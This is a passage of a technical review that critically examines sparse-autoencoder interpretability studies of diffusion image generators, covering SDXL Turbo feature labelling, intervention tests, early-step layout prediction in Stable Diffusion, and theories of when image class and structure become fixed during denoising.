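Kadkhodaie and colleagues identified what a channel responds to by looking at the images that activate it most. This is practical for a few dozen channels, but a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features per layer, so researchers need a routine for labelling them and a test that can show when a label is wrong.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, developed such a routine for SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image U-Net distilled from Stable Diffusion XL to need only one to four steps. They collected activations in one-step mode, where the network turns pure noise into a finished picture in a single run, so all their training data comes from the highest noise level. The results don't transfer directly to the first step of an ordinary model, because that step's output is close to a blurry average, while SDXL Turbo has to produce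 in one run the details that other models leave to later steps. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains a single dictionary for many blocks and steps, also points out that dictionaries from one-step mode leave out any change over denoising time.

### Collecting block updates

SDXL Turbo's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. At every image location, each block adds its result to a running total:

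D_out = D_in + T(D_in, c)

Here D_in is the total before the block, c is the list of prompt vectors, and T(D_in, c) is the block's update. Surkov and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the updates to learn what each block contributes, since the total also contains everything that earlier blocks added. Suppose earlier blocks have added (4, 0) at some location and this block adds (0, 1). The total is (4, 1), and the earlier contribution has 16 times the squared length of the new one. A dictionary trained on totals would mostly learn to reproduce the earlier contribution. But later layers work from the total, so a dictionary of updates doesn't cover all the information available to them.

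To choose blocks, the researchers switched off each of the 11 in turn and compared the images for five prompts. Four blocks mattered most: down.2.1 in the encoder, mid.0 in the middle, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the decoder. Switching off down.2.1 changed the size, orientation and framing of objects. Most colour and texture seemed to come from up.0.1.

### Training the dictionaries

Surkov and colleagues generated images for 1.5 million captions. For each image, a block's update is a 16×16 grid of 1,280-entry vectors, which gives 384 million training vectors per block. They trained one TopK autoencoder for each block, shared across all locations, and chose 5,120 features.

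A feature that never ranks among the k highest scores gets no training signal, so it can stay inactive, or "dead", permanently. Surkov and colleagues counted a feature as dead after 10 million consecutive training examples without activation. They added a second term to the loss, with a weight of 1/32, that scores a reconstruction made from up to 256 dead features, which gives those features a training signal. No dead features remained at the end of training.

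Raising the number of active features per location, k, improves the reconstruction but makes the whole description harder for a person to take in. With k = 10, one block's activity for one image has at most 2,560 active entries over the 256 locations. With k = 160, the setting of the paper's best dictionaries, the limit is 40,960.

### Writing the labels

For each feature in down.2.1, Surkov and colleagues showed GPT-4o, a vision-language model, a series of generated images. The series started with images on which the feature was inactive and rose in activation to the strongest examples. It included masked copies that hid everything outside the active region. GPT-4o then labeled the feature with a phrase of at most 15 words. Some labels are concrete, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", but others are vague enough to fit many pictures, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure".

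The captions were unsatisfactory for the other three blocks, whose features have subtler effects, so the researchers interpreted those features by inspection. The table gives their reading of each block. Specificity is the average similarity between images that strongly activate the same feature, measured by CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. Random pairs score 0.57, and images generated from the same prompt score 0.89.

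| Block | Apparent role | Variance explained at k = 10 (%) | Specificity, dictionary features | Specificity, single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 73.7 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | Unclear, more abstract | 58.8 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 64.2 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture, style | 67.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Dictionary features are more specific than neurons in every block, but only slightly in mid.0. Several features in that block respond to position, such as the image border or the lower right of a face. The transformer blocks receive no explicit position signal, yet linear probes on their inputs identified the grid location with at least 95% accuracy. A feature labelled from the images that activate it most could therefore be tracking position more than content.

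Features can also be identified in other ways. Tinaz and colleagues match them to the object masks of a segmentation model. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no written labels. It averages CLIP-style embeddings of the image patches that activate a feature, then searches those averages with a text query such as "red dress". None of these methods can establish what a feature does, because they describe only when it is active.

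### Checking the labels by intervention

Surkov and colleagues tested what a feature does by adding a multiple of its direction to the block's update. The multiple can vary across the image. They added it to the original update rather than to the autoencoder's reconstruction, because substituting the reconstruction would itself have changed the image.

In the cleanest test, the researchers left the prompt empty, turned on one feature in down.2.1, turned off the rest, and compared the resulting image with that feature's caption. The average CLIP similarity was 0.19, versus 0.21 for the images that had originally activated the feature and 0.12 for random images. GPT-4o wrote the captions without seeing the empty-prompt images. This is good evidence that the features cause roughly what their captions describe and don't merely reflect words in the prompt.

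The labels did worse at predicting when a feature would be active. For each caption, the researchers took the 100 most similar prompts out of 1.5 million and generated images from them. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of those images, compared with 6% for a random baseline, and it covered more than a tenth of the picture in 40%. Imprecise captions or images that ignore the prompt may explain some of the misses, but an inactive "sneakers" feature still doesn't show that an image has no sneakers.

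Changing features that were already active gave clear but less conclusive results. For a picture of a sloth professor at a barbecue, the researchers added −6 times one feature's activation to its existing value, and strings of lights disappeared from the background. Adding −1 times the activation would have been enough to cancel the feature, so −6 left it at −5 times its original value. Activations in this dictionary are never negative, so the network was running on inputs that it never encounters in normal use. The experiment shows that the feature's direction is related to the lights, but not how much the network relies on it at ordinary strength.

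The same kind of intervention showed how local the features are. At strength −5, pixels in the active region of an up.0.1 feature changed by 73 out of a possible 765, and pixels elsewhere by 16. For down.2.1, the figures were 124 and 94, which fits its role in composition. (The table's caption lists the two regions in the opposite order, but only this order agrees with the authors' conclusion.)

For a larger test, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark of 296 prompt pairs in nine edit categories. The prompts in a pair differ in one respect, such as a pig versus a bunny, and both generations start from the same noise. A segmentation model marks the relevant region in each image. The researchers then rank the features by how much their share of the activation differs between the regions. If a feature accounts for 5% of the activation inside the pig and 1% inside the bunny, it scores 0.04.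 Finally, they generate the bunny again while adding the top pig features and subtracting bunny features.

A good edit moves the image towards the new prompt while changing the rest as little as possible. By this standard, dictionary features beat individual neurons in eight of the nine categories. They failed at deleting objects, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. They also beat a simpler method that copies the block's entire update from one image to the other, though that method was also highly effective. As more features were transferred, the dictionary's results approached the simpler method's. So the raw activations already contain the information needed for the edit, and the dictionary's advantage is that it can transfer a smaller part of them.

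The edits relied mostly on up.0.1 for colour, material, background and style, and on up.0.0 for everything else. Switching off down.2.1 changes the whole composition, but the edits rarely used that block, possibly because paired prompts with the same starting noise already have similar compositions, which leaves little for it to change.

### Generating the image that a feature responds to

Images from a dataset can only show what the dataset contains. Feature visualisation, a method from earlier work on image classifiers, instead creates an input that activates a feature as strongly as possible. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) adapted this method to latent diffusion. It used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on artistic styles, and a sparse autoencoder that Cywiński and Deja had trained on one of its decoder layers.

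1. At each time step, count how often the feature is among the 20 most active across the training images. Pick up to three peaks, at least 100 time steps apart out of 1,000.
2. Generate a starting image while pushing the model's activations along the feature's direction.
3. Run the denoiser on that image's compressed grid at a peak time step and measure the feature's activation. Adding the matching amount of noise first is optional, because it helped some features and harmed others.
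4. Adjust the grid to raise the activation, with penalties that discourage speckle and extreme values, and repeat 100 times.
5. Decode the grid into a picture.

The visualisations of raw channels were mostly incoherent. One channel produced a mixture of eyes, paws, feathers and fur. Feature 9984 of the autoencoder produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right at all its peaks and from different random seeds. The dataset images that activated it shared this diagonal arrangement but no object or texture, so a labeller could easily have missed the pattern.

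Another feature, number 10331, produced human figures at two of its three peaks. Its highest activation, 6.7, was at time step 621, the peak where it was active least often. That step has σ of about 2.5 on Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule. Generation starts near σ = 15, so even this peak is some way from the start.

The method depends on its starting image, and without one every attempt collapsed into noise. Because the starting image comes from amplifying the same feature, a visualisation can inherit content from it. This probably doesn't explain feature 9984's diagonal, since its starting images were plain grey and beige. The only evaluation is visual inspection. Szokalski and Modrzejewski say they studied the first 30 features of the layer, yet their main examples are numbered around 10,000, so the success rate for a typical feature is unknown. The visualisations also push activations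 well beyond their normal range. Feature 9984 reached 10.6, against a usual maximum of 3 to 4.

### Starting from a human concept

In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) reversed the procedure by choosing a concept, such as smiling, and then looking for the features associated with it. They used middle-block activations from denoisers for faces, dogs and churches, at time steps 500 to 999 out of 1,000. On a variance-preserving schedule, these steps correspond to σ above about 3.4, so the method covers the early steps of an ordinary diffusion model.

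The activations came from real photographs by inversion, which runs a deterministic sampler backwards to find the noise that would generate a given photograph. After training a sparse autoencoder on the activations, He and colleagues fitted a linear map from its feature activations z to a change in the middle block:

Δh = W z + b

They trained W so that the change moves the image along the CLIP direction from "face" to "smiling face", with a penalty for altering pixels. They then assigned the features with the largest weights in W to smiling.

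Two tests checked how well the chosen features matched their assigned concept. In the first, a classifier used only those features to predict whether a photograph shows the concept, on balanced data where guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the second, images were edited using only the top feature, and the edits were scored by precision, the average change in the target attribute divided by the average change in all other attributes.

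| Concept | Accuracy, 1 feature (%) | Accuracy, 16 features (%) | Edit precision | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1 | 99.3 | 4.47 | 3.36 |
| Big nose | 67.5 | 81.8 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Young | 65.5 | 85.5 | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Beard | 75.7 | 92.9 | 2.16 | 2.06 |
| Blond hair | 67.7 | 93.8 | 1.39 | 1.30 |

He and colleagues say that all the classifiers with 16 features are more than 93% accurate, but three of the five fall short in their own figures. A single feature is a weak detector. The comparison lacks a classifier trained on 16 raw channels, which would show how much the dictionary adds. The accuracies also combine activations from 50 time steps, so we can't tell from them how much the very first step contributes.

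The method's wins in the editing comparison are less impressive than they look. Each score is an average over 32 images, and for four of the five concepts the lead is small compared with the variation between images. The score measures the size of a change but not its direction, so removing a smile scores as well as adding one. The scores also vary considerably depending on which classifier measures the attributes. The description of the method is also inconsistent. The main text gives a dictionary of 65,536 features and one edit per generation, while the appendix gives a dictionary a quarter of that size and an edit at every step from 999 to 500.

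A successful edit also doesn't show that the dictionary contains a "smiling" direction. When the top feature is number i, the edit adds a multiple of column i of W, which the supervised training produced, rather than the feature's own direction in the autoencoder. The feature determines only where the edit applies and how strongly.

### What a dictionary leaves out

A label covers only the part of the activation that the dictionary reproduces. In SDXL Turbo with k = 10, the dictionaries leave between 26% and 41% of the variance unexplained, depending on the block. Surkov and colleagues measured the effect on images by replacing one block's update with the dictionary's reconstruction. The average pixel changed by 65 out of a possible 765 for down.2.1 but by only 44 for mid.0, even though the dictionary explains less of mid.0's variance. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to how much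 of the image a dictionary accounts for.

High explained variance doesn't show that the features are the right ones either. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the reconstruction loss decides what a dictionary represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences on artificial data with known features. Each data point mixed about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions were much more common than others. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 features each, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK, the kind that Surkov and colleagues used, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. If real denoisers behave similarly,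 a dictionary is most likely to miss rare content.

Dictionaries trained on SDXL Turbo had no dead features, but this doesn't seem to be true of all diffusion models. Xu and colleagues trained 150 dictionaries on two transformer-based image generators and found that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while using few of its features. They label a feature only if it is active in at least 64 different images, a sensible minimum for any labelling method.

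### Training the same dictionary twice

A dictionary that lists the features a network really uses should come out roughly the same in a second training run, but dictionaries for language models don't. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. TopK autoencoders were less stable than an older design.

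Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a milder reading. In their language-model experiments, the features that reappear across runs account for most of the reconstruction and predictive performance. The unstable features each matter little, but together they cover directions that are reproducible. For example, if activations were spread evenly over a plane, one dictionary could describe them with arrows pointing up, down, left and right, and another with four diagonal arrows. Both would reproduce every point exactly, even though each arrow is 45 degrees from its nearest match in the other dictionary.

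Studies of diffusion models have mostly not compared dictionaries across repeated training runs. Surkov and colleagues do not make this comparison. Xu and colleagues trained 150 dictionaries, one for each combination of two models, five layers, three autoencoder designs and five input settings, so none was a repeat. A claim like "feature 4539 is the sloth's face" therefore describes one dictionary and may not hold for another. Claims about whole blocks are safer. For instance, researchers also see the compositional role of down.2.1 when they switch the block off, without using any dictionary.

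### Random dictionaries and untrained networks

Surkov and colleagues compared their features with neurons, principal components (the directions of greatest variation) and copied updates. Korznikov and colleagues introduced a harsher comparison, but ran it only on language models. They trained autoencoders in which some parts kept or stayed close to their random starting values. One version froze the feature directions, another let them move only slightly, and a third froze the weights that determine when each feature is active.

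These restricted autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They scored 0.79 for explained variance, against 0.85 for the fully trained ones, 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic ratings of interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. Part of the reason may be the large number of random directions available. In a plane, 64 random directions are on average less than 6 degrees apart, so one of them lies close to any target. In the thousands of dimensions of a language model, no single random direction comes that close, but training can still choose which of 73,728 directions to combine.

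This result casts some doubt on the evidence from diffusion models, because the scores that the random parts nearly matched are similar in kind to those that support the labels in SDXL Turbo. Training an image dictionary with frozen random directions would show how much of the dictionary features' lead in specificity over neurons (0.76 against 0.65 in down.2.1) comes from learning the directions. The experiment would need only the same activations and a second training run.

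A separate control would train the autoencoder as usual, but on a denoiser with random weights. None of the diffusion studies above does this, and freezing parts of the autoencoder doesn't replace it, because the underlying language models were fully trained. In one-step mode, the control would only require feeding the same noise and prompts to an untrained U-Net, training a dictionary on its activations, and labelling each feature using the pictures that the trained model makes from those inputs. The prompt vectors come from a trained language model, so even an untrained U-Net would probably yield some features that look like "dress" or "kitchen". Those features would fail the empty-prompt test, because an untrained network can't generate images of dresses or kitchens.

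## What the first steps of generation already contain

The CIFAR-10 probes and the SDXL Turbo dictionaries do not establish what an ordinary diffusion model represents when generation begins. Tinaz and colleagues recorded Stable Diffusion's activations at that point and compared them with the final image.

### Dictionaries for three moments of generation

Tinaz and colleagues generated images for 200,000 captions, using a guidance strength of 7.5 and 50 steps of the DDIM sampler, which is deterministic by default. At the first step, halfway through and at the last step, they stored the updates of the middle block, which works on an 8×8 grid, and of the nearest cross-attention blocks in the encoder and decoder, which work on 16×16 grids. On Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the noise level σ at these points is about 15, about 1.6 and almost 0.

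They trained 36 dictionaries of 5,120 features each, one for every combination of block, time, prompt (the caption or an empty one) and number of active features per location (10 or 20). The dictionaries for the first step reconstruct activations best. With 20 active features, the middle-block dictionary for the captioned run explains 63% of the variance at the first step and 57% at the other two. Activations are probably easier to compress when images differ only in their noise and captions, so the better reconstruction doesn't mean that the first step has the richest features.

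The labels come from image masks instead of written descriptions. A chain of three vision models names the objects in each finished image, locates them and outlines them. A feature receives an object's name if the area shared by its active region and the object's outline is more than half of the total area the two cover together. After 40,000 images, each feature has a list of names, such as "grass, lawn, golf course".

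The names in each of these lists are less closely related at the first step. Tinaz and colleagues turned the names into vectors with Word2Vec, a model that gives related words similar vectors, and measured how close the names in each list were to their average. The score rose from 0.59 at the first step to 0.66 at the last. The average similarity between the lists of different features fell from 0.43 to 0.34, so features are easier to tell apart near the end of generation.

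### Predicting where objects will appear

The prediction test used 5,000 captions that had played no part in training or labelling.

1. Generate an image and store the features that are active at the chosen step.
2. At each grid location, take the strongest features and average the word vectors of their labels.
3. Compare this average with the word vector of a noun from the caption, such as "church", and mark every location where the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold.
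4. Compare the marked region with the object's outline in the finished image, using the same overlap measure as for labelling, intersection over union (IoU).

At the first step, the middle block's features gave an average IoU of about 0.26. Accuracy was much higher halfway through generation and then levelled off. The levelling-off is partly an artefact, because the outlines from the vision models are often less accurate than the predictions from late features. In one picture of a church, the features at the last step left out the doors and windows, probably because more specific features represented those parts instead.

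The decoder block gave the most accurate masks and the middle block the least accurate, which Tinaz and colleagues attribute to the middle block's coarser grid. Features from the captioned run did better than those from the empty-prompt run.

The test excludes nouns that the vision models didn't detect in the finished image, so it measures how well the features locate an object that did appear, not whether they predict that it will appear.

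### What an overlap of 0.26 is worth

An IoU of 0.26 is hard to interpret without the score of a baseline that ignores the network. If an object fills a 4×4 square at the center of an 8×8 grid, marking the whole image as "object" scores 16/64 = 0.25, and marking only the central 6×6 square scores 16/36 = 0.44. The second score stays the same if the object moves one cell in any direction, but it falls to 0 for a small object in a corner. The average score of a fixed guess therefore depends on how large and how central the objects in the test images are.

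Tinaz and colleagues report a baseline of this kind for their interventions, but neither the main text nor the appendices include one for the masks, whether a random guess, a central box or the usual position of each noun. Accuracy rises over time, so the later features carry information about the individual image, but that doesn't establish how much of the 0.26 comes from such information.

The labelling method could also reproduce a central-box guess by accident. At every stage of generation, Tinaz and colleagues found features that are active in fixed places, such as a corner or along an edge, whatever the image shows. They suspect that these features fill the autoencoder's quota of active features when there are too few meaningful ones. A feature that is always active in the central 36 cells would overlap a 20-cell object there by 20/36, or 0.56, and so be labelled with the object's name.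 If that name were "dog", the method would then predict a dog in the middle of every image whose caption mentions one.

Even a score well above such baselines would not be surprising in itself, because the sampler is deterministic. The starting noise and the prompt fix the finished image, and the first-step activations depend on the same two inputs. The experiment can show that a simple rule can predict part of the layout directly from the features, without running the remaining 49 steps.

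Other researchers have also found layout information in the starting noise. *Consistent Image Layout Editing with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that edits to an image's layout sometimes fail with one starting noise and not with another. Its method pastes the objects into the desired arrangement, runs the sampler backwards on this collage to t = 0.7 and blends the result with random noise. Deng et al. (2026), in *Training-Free Object-Background Compositional T2I via Dynamic Spatial Guidance and Multi-Path Pruning*, describe an earlier method, Be Decisive, that trains a small predictor to estimate object positions from the noise. Such a predictor would be a natural comparison for features from early denoising steps, since it shows how much of the layout can be predicted before denoising begins.

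### Words or noise

A caption usually names objects without giving their positions, so the prompt alone can't explain a correct prediction of where a particular dog will stand. It can still contribute a lot, because phrases such as "in the background" suggest a position and many things have usual places, such as sky at the top and grass at the bottom. Cross-attention also makes the word "dog" available to the network at every location, so a slight bias in the noise may be enough to determine where the features place the dog.

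Tinaz and colleagues could still extract a coarse layout at the first step from the run with an empty prompt, though less accurately. That run's activations contain no words from the caption, so the caption can't be the only source of the signal. However, a feature could still track the positions where objects usually appear without using any words.

Whether the starting noise sets the layout also depends on the prompt. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) describes a small network that adjusts the starting noise to suit a given prompt. When the denoiser then received a similar prompt, for a tiger in the wild, the picture kept the layout from the adjusted noise. With a prompt for a laptop, classifier-free guidance allowed the picture to depart from that layout. Tinaz and colleagues used guidance throughout, so their first-step features reflect both the noise and the prompt.

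Two tests would separate the caption's contribution from the noise's. Researchers could predict the layout of one image from the first-step features of another image with the same caption but different noise, and the drop in accuracy would measure how much the prediction depends on the noise. They could also keep the noise and change the caption. Both tests only require generating more images, but Tinaz and colleagues do not report them.

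### Moving objects and changing styles

To test whether the features influence the picture, Tinaz and colleagues tried to force an object into one quarter of it by editing the middle block. They collected every feature whose list contained the object's name, added those features' directions at locations inside the target quarter, and subtracted them elsewhere. The added amount was

β · ‖z‖ · (sum of the chosen directions)

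where z is the list of feature activations at that location and β sets the strength. The published formula departs slightly from its description, which is to set the features to 0 outside the target. That would require subtracting each direction multiplied by its activation, but the formula subtracts each direction once.

For style, they added the direction of a single feature at every location. They chose three features from the halfway point of generation, for cartoons, beach scenes and paintings, and used label similarity to match them to features at the other two times.

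| | Early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time t | 1.0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0 |
| Noise level σ, approximate | 15 to 2.3 | 2.3 to 0.6 | below 0.6 |
| Strength β, layout edits | 4,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Object in the target quarter (%) | 80 | 35 | 23 |
| Style edits counted as successes (%) | 69 | 93 | 78 |
| Average gain in similarity to the style | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Change to the whole image (LPIPS) | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

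Early edits put the object in the intended quarter of the image 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In the examples, other content remained, such as the flower in a picture of a bee. Edits in the middle stage distorted the pictures and left objects where they were. One edit meant to put a book in the top left quarter turned a teacup there into a book and left the large book in the scene alone. Edits in the final stage changed only small details.

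Style edits followed a different pattern. Early ones rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, and middle ones changed the style but kept the arrangement. Late ones altered only minor textures. LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person, confirms that early edits changed the picture most. (The paper's discussion of these results swaps the early and final success rates. The table above follows the full results.)

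The success rates for style are much less informative than those for layout. An edit counts as a success if it raises the image's CLIP similarity to the style's labels by any amount, so even a meaningless change would succeed fairly often. That would explain why edits in the final stage succeed 78% of the time while barely changing the image. The average gain in similarity separates the stages better. It is about three times larger in the middle stage than in the early or final one.

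The failure of early style edits is also informative only if the edits used the right feature. Separate dictionaries don't normally share a numbering, yet the cartoon feature is number 1722 at all three timesteps. Shared starting weights are a likely explanation, although the paper doesn't discuss this. They would not guarantee that the feature means the same thing at the first step, where the labels are least precise.

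### How far the layout result reaches

The layout test covered ten objects that Tinaz and colleagues chose because they are common in the captions: bee, book, dog, apple, banana, cat, car, phone, door and bird. All ten are compact enough to fit in one corner of a picture, so the result may not extend to crowds, scenery or several objects in a particular arrangement. Ten objects and four target quarters give 40 combinations. If each was tried once, 10 successes would be expected by chance. The 35% in the middle stage would then be 14 successes, which could easily be luck, while 80% would be 32, which could not.

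The score also comes from another vision model, CLIPSeg, which rates how well each pixel matches the object's name. The edit counts as a success if the centre of mass of these ratings lies in the target quarter. This test doesn't check whether the object looks right or appears more than once.

The early stage covers the first 20 of 50 steps. If the edit was active throughout, the 80% success rate is evidence that the layout can be adjusted during those steps, which is a weaker claim than control at the very first step. The stages are also hard to compare because edit strength differs between them by up to a factor of ten. The distortions at β = 400 suggest that a stronger edit in the middle stage would damage the image before moving the object. A plot of success against strength would settle the question, but Tinaz and colleagues varied the strength only for style edits.

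They attribute the large value of β at the start to leakage, meaning that information reaches the output by routes that bypass the edit. These routes are the skip connections, which go around the middle block, and the run with the empty prompt, which the edit does not change.

The second route is less convincing because editing only the captioned run should make the edit stronger at that step. The guidance formula adds ω times the difference between the two runs, so it multiplies a change made only to the captioned run by 1 + ω, or 8.5 here. Editing both runs equally would have kept the change at its original size.

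Skip connections matter more as generation proceeds. At σ of about 15, the noisy input contains hardly any visible layout for the encoder to pass on. At σ of about 1.6, the layout is visible, and the decoder can get it from the skip connections whatever the middle block contains. Middle-stage edits may therefore fail because the layout is final, as Tinaz and colleagues conclude, or only because the middle block no longer controls it. Surkov and colleagues' edits to SDXL Turbo relied mostly on decoder blocks, which suggests repeating the layout edit there, or in all three blocks at once.

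The broad sequence agrees with older observations made without looking inside the network. *Directed Diffusion* (2023) describes a technique that switches the prompt from "dog" to "espresso machine" partway through generation. The resulting image keeps the dog's position and shape because the early steps have already set them.

### Adding noise and regenerating

Another way to find when an image's properties become fixed is to add a chosen amount of noise to a finished image and let the model generate a new one from there. Any property that survives must have been recoverable from the noisy version. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, did this with a denoiser trained on 256×256 ImageNet photographs without class labels.

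Their sampler is stochastic, unlike the one in the Stable Diffusion experiments, so the experiment tests what the noisy image determines about the final image regardless of the randomness in later steps.

With a little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. Past a certain amount of noise, the new image suddenly belonged to a different class, but parts of the original remained. A jaguar had the paws and ears of the dog in the original photograph, and a sofa's armrests had the shape of a car's headlights.

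To measure this, Sclocchi and colleagues passed the original and regenerated images through ConvNeXt, a network trained to classify photographs. Its first layers respond to local details and its last to the class. They compared the two images' activations at each layer for 10,000 starting images. Similarity in the last layer dropped sharply at about half the maximum noising time, while similarity in the first layers declined smoothly. Beyond the drop, similarity became greatest in the first layers. ResNets, another family of classifiers, showed the same pattern.

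This partly contradicts the common claim that heavy noise in diffusion preserves only large-scale features. In these experiments, local parts survived more noise than the identity of the whole did. The evidence depends on equating a classifier's early layers with low-level features, which the examples make plausible.

Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, then asked whether the changes come in blocks. They divided each image into 49 patches, described each patch with a vector from CLIP and recorded how far each vector moved after regeneration. If σᵢ is the change in patch i and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between the changes in patches i and j, the typical block size is

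χ = (sum of all Cᵢⱼ) / (sum of all Cᵢᵢ)

χ is 1 if all patches change independently and 7 if they change in perfect unison in groups of seven. For ImageNet photographs, χ peaked when the noising time was 0.6 to 0.7 of its maximum, near the point where the class changes. For text, χ also peaked at an intermediate noise level. Noising times are positions in a noise schedule, not noise levels, so the difference between 0.6 to 0.7 and the first study's figure of one half may not mean much.

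Photographs have strong low-frequency content, so noise wipes out fine patterns first and broad ones last. This property alone doesn't produce a peak. When Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the experiment on artificial random fields with this property and no other structure, the changing regions grew steadily with noise and were largest at the highest noise level. A peak at an intermediate noise level therefore suggests that the data have additional organisation, in which a decision about the whole affects many parts together.

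### Why the class changes abruptly

To explain the sudden change, Sclocchi and colleagues used a model that generates data through a tree. The class, at the root, produces a string of s symbols, each of which produces another string of s symbols, and so on for L levels. The symbols at the bottom are the visible data. Each level has v possible symbols, and each symbol can produce any of m different strings. These strings are chosen at random when the model is set up. For example, a leopard would produce a head and paws, the head would produce eyes and ears, and an eye could be drawn in several ways.

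Only some strings are possible. With 32 symbols and strings of length 2, there are 1,024 pairs, and if each symbol has 8 versions, the rules allow 32 × 8 = 256 of them. The fraction allowed is f = 0.25, or in general

f = m / v^(s−1)

Because only some pairs of symbols are allowed, a denoiser can correct errors. If noise changes one symbol in a pair, the result is probably not an allowed pair, and the other symbol helps to recover the original. In the tree model, the belief propagation algorithm does this optimally by passing probabilities up from the visible symbols to the class and back down.

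Let p be the average probability that the algorithm gives to the correct symbol at one level. Averaging over the random rules, Sclocchi and colleagues found that the probability one level higher is

p′ = [pˢ + f·q·(1 − pˢ)] / [pˢ + f·(1 − pˢ)], with q = (m − 1)/(mv − 1)

In the example above, this formula has a threshold at about p = 0.29. If the probability starts at 0.35, it rises at each level (0.38, 0.41, 0.47 and so on) and reaches 0.97 after ten. If it starts at 0.25, it falls to 0.03, which is no better than guessing among 32 classes. A modest difference in noise at the bottom of the tree therefore determines whether the class is recoverable, and the change gets sharper as the tree gets deeper.

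The dividing line exists only if s·f is less than 1. In the example, s·f is 0.5. With 24 versions per symbol instead of 8, s·f would be 1.5, and even slight noise would make the class of a very deep tree unrecoverable because too many wrong strings would look legitimate.

The probability of recovering the visible symbols changes smoothly with noise because each symbol carries its own evidence. Above the noise threshold, many symbols therefore survive even though the class is lost, and the denoiser generates a sample of a new class that keeps them. This reproduces the jaguar with the dog's paws.

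The theory assumes a perfect denoiser and data generated by a tree, and neither assumption holds exactly for photographs. Sclocchi and colleagues note that a U-Net resembles belief propagation, with an encoder that passes information up, a decoder that passes it down, and skip connections that join the two. This suggests looking in the middle block, which would hold the highest-level variables if trained U-Nets compute this way. Whether they do is an open question, and the paper's experiments don't examine the denoiser's activations.

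The model in the photograph experiment had to determine the class without a prompt, whereas Stable Diffusion gets it from the prompt. The sudden change therefore doesn't conflict with finding features labelled "dog" at the first step.

### The order depends on the space

Classes, outlines and edges may also arrive in a different order depending on how the model stores images. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, measured this using the identity that Guo and colleagues proved, which links information to denoising error. Let γ = 1/σ² be the signal-to-noise ratio, m₀ the smallest possible squared error when the denoiser gets only the noisy image, and m_Y the smallest error when it also knows some property Y of the clean image. Then the information that the noisy image carries about Y grows at the rate

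D_Y = ½ (m₀ − m_Y)

The rule makes sense at both extremes. If knowing Y doesn't help remove noise at some level, that level reveals nothing more about Y. If it helps a lot, the noisy image is just starting to reveal Y at that level.

Pan and colleagues applied this to the object's class, its outline (the mask) and the edges inside the outline, in that order. They trained denoisers that received none of these, the class alone, the class and mask, or all three, and measured the difference in error at each addition. This avoids counting shared information twice, since a mask may already reveal something about the class. They used 485 ImageNet classes for which an automatic method produced reliable masks.

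The order varied across the four kinds of image representation that they tested:

- In raw pixels, the mask arrived earlier in generation than the class, and more strongly.
- In VAVAE, a compressed space aligned with the features of a pretrained vision network, the class came before the mask, but the mask and edges overlapped.
- In RAE, a space built directly from such features, the order was strictly class, mask, edges. The peaks were at σ of about 6.5, 4.0 and 2.4.
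- In SDVAE, a compressed space of the type that Stable Diffusion uses, the strict order did not appear.

"Coarse before fine" is therefore an incomplete description. Pan and colleagues confirmed, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, that low spatial frequencies appear before high ones in pixel models. But class is not a spatial frequency, and whether the network can determine it before the outline depends on how prominently the representation encodes it. The early layout features in Stable Diffusion may partly reflect its compressed space, which was designed mainly for reconstructing images. A model working in a space like RAE might have much less information about layout at the first step and more about the kind of scene.

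The spaces with clearer ordering also trained faster. After up to 200 passes through the data under matched conditions, FID (a measure of the gap between generated and real images, where lower is better) was 78.5 for pixels, 30.8 for SDVAE, 21.2 for VAVAE and 8.4 for RAE. Four spaces are too few to show more than a loose association, and Pan and colleagues don't claim that clearer ordering causes faster training.

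The pixel result needs the most caution. Adding the mask lowered the validation error from 0.0540 to 0.0518, and adding the edges lowered it only to 0.0516. Differences this small could come from how well each denoiser was trained as much as from the information in the images. Pan and colleagues ran each model once, and they report that the conclusions can depend on whether training starts from a pretrained network or from scratch. The class still peaked first when they put the mask before the class, but they tested this order only for RAE.

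## Whether features carry over from step to step

Tinaz and colleagues used a separate dictionary for each step, so they could match features across steps only by their labels. Two features with similar labels can point in quite different directions in activation space, so testing whether the network uses the same features early and late requires a dictionary that covers more than one step.

### Four designs

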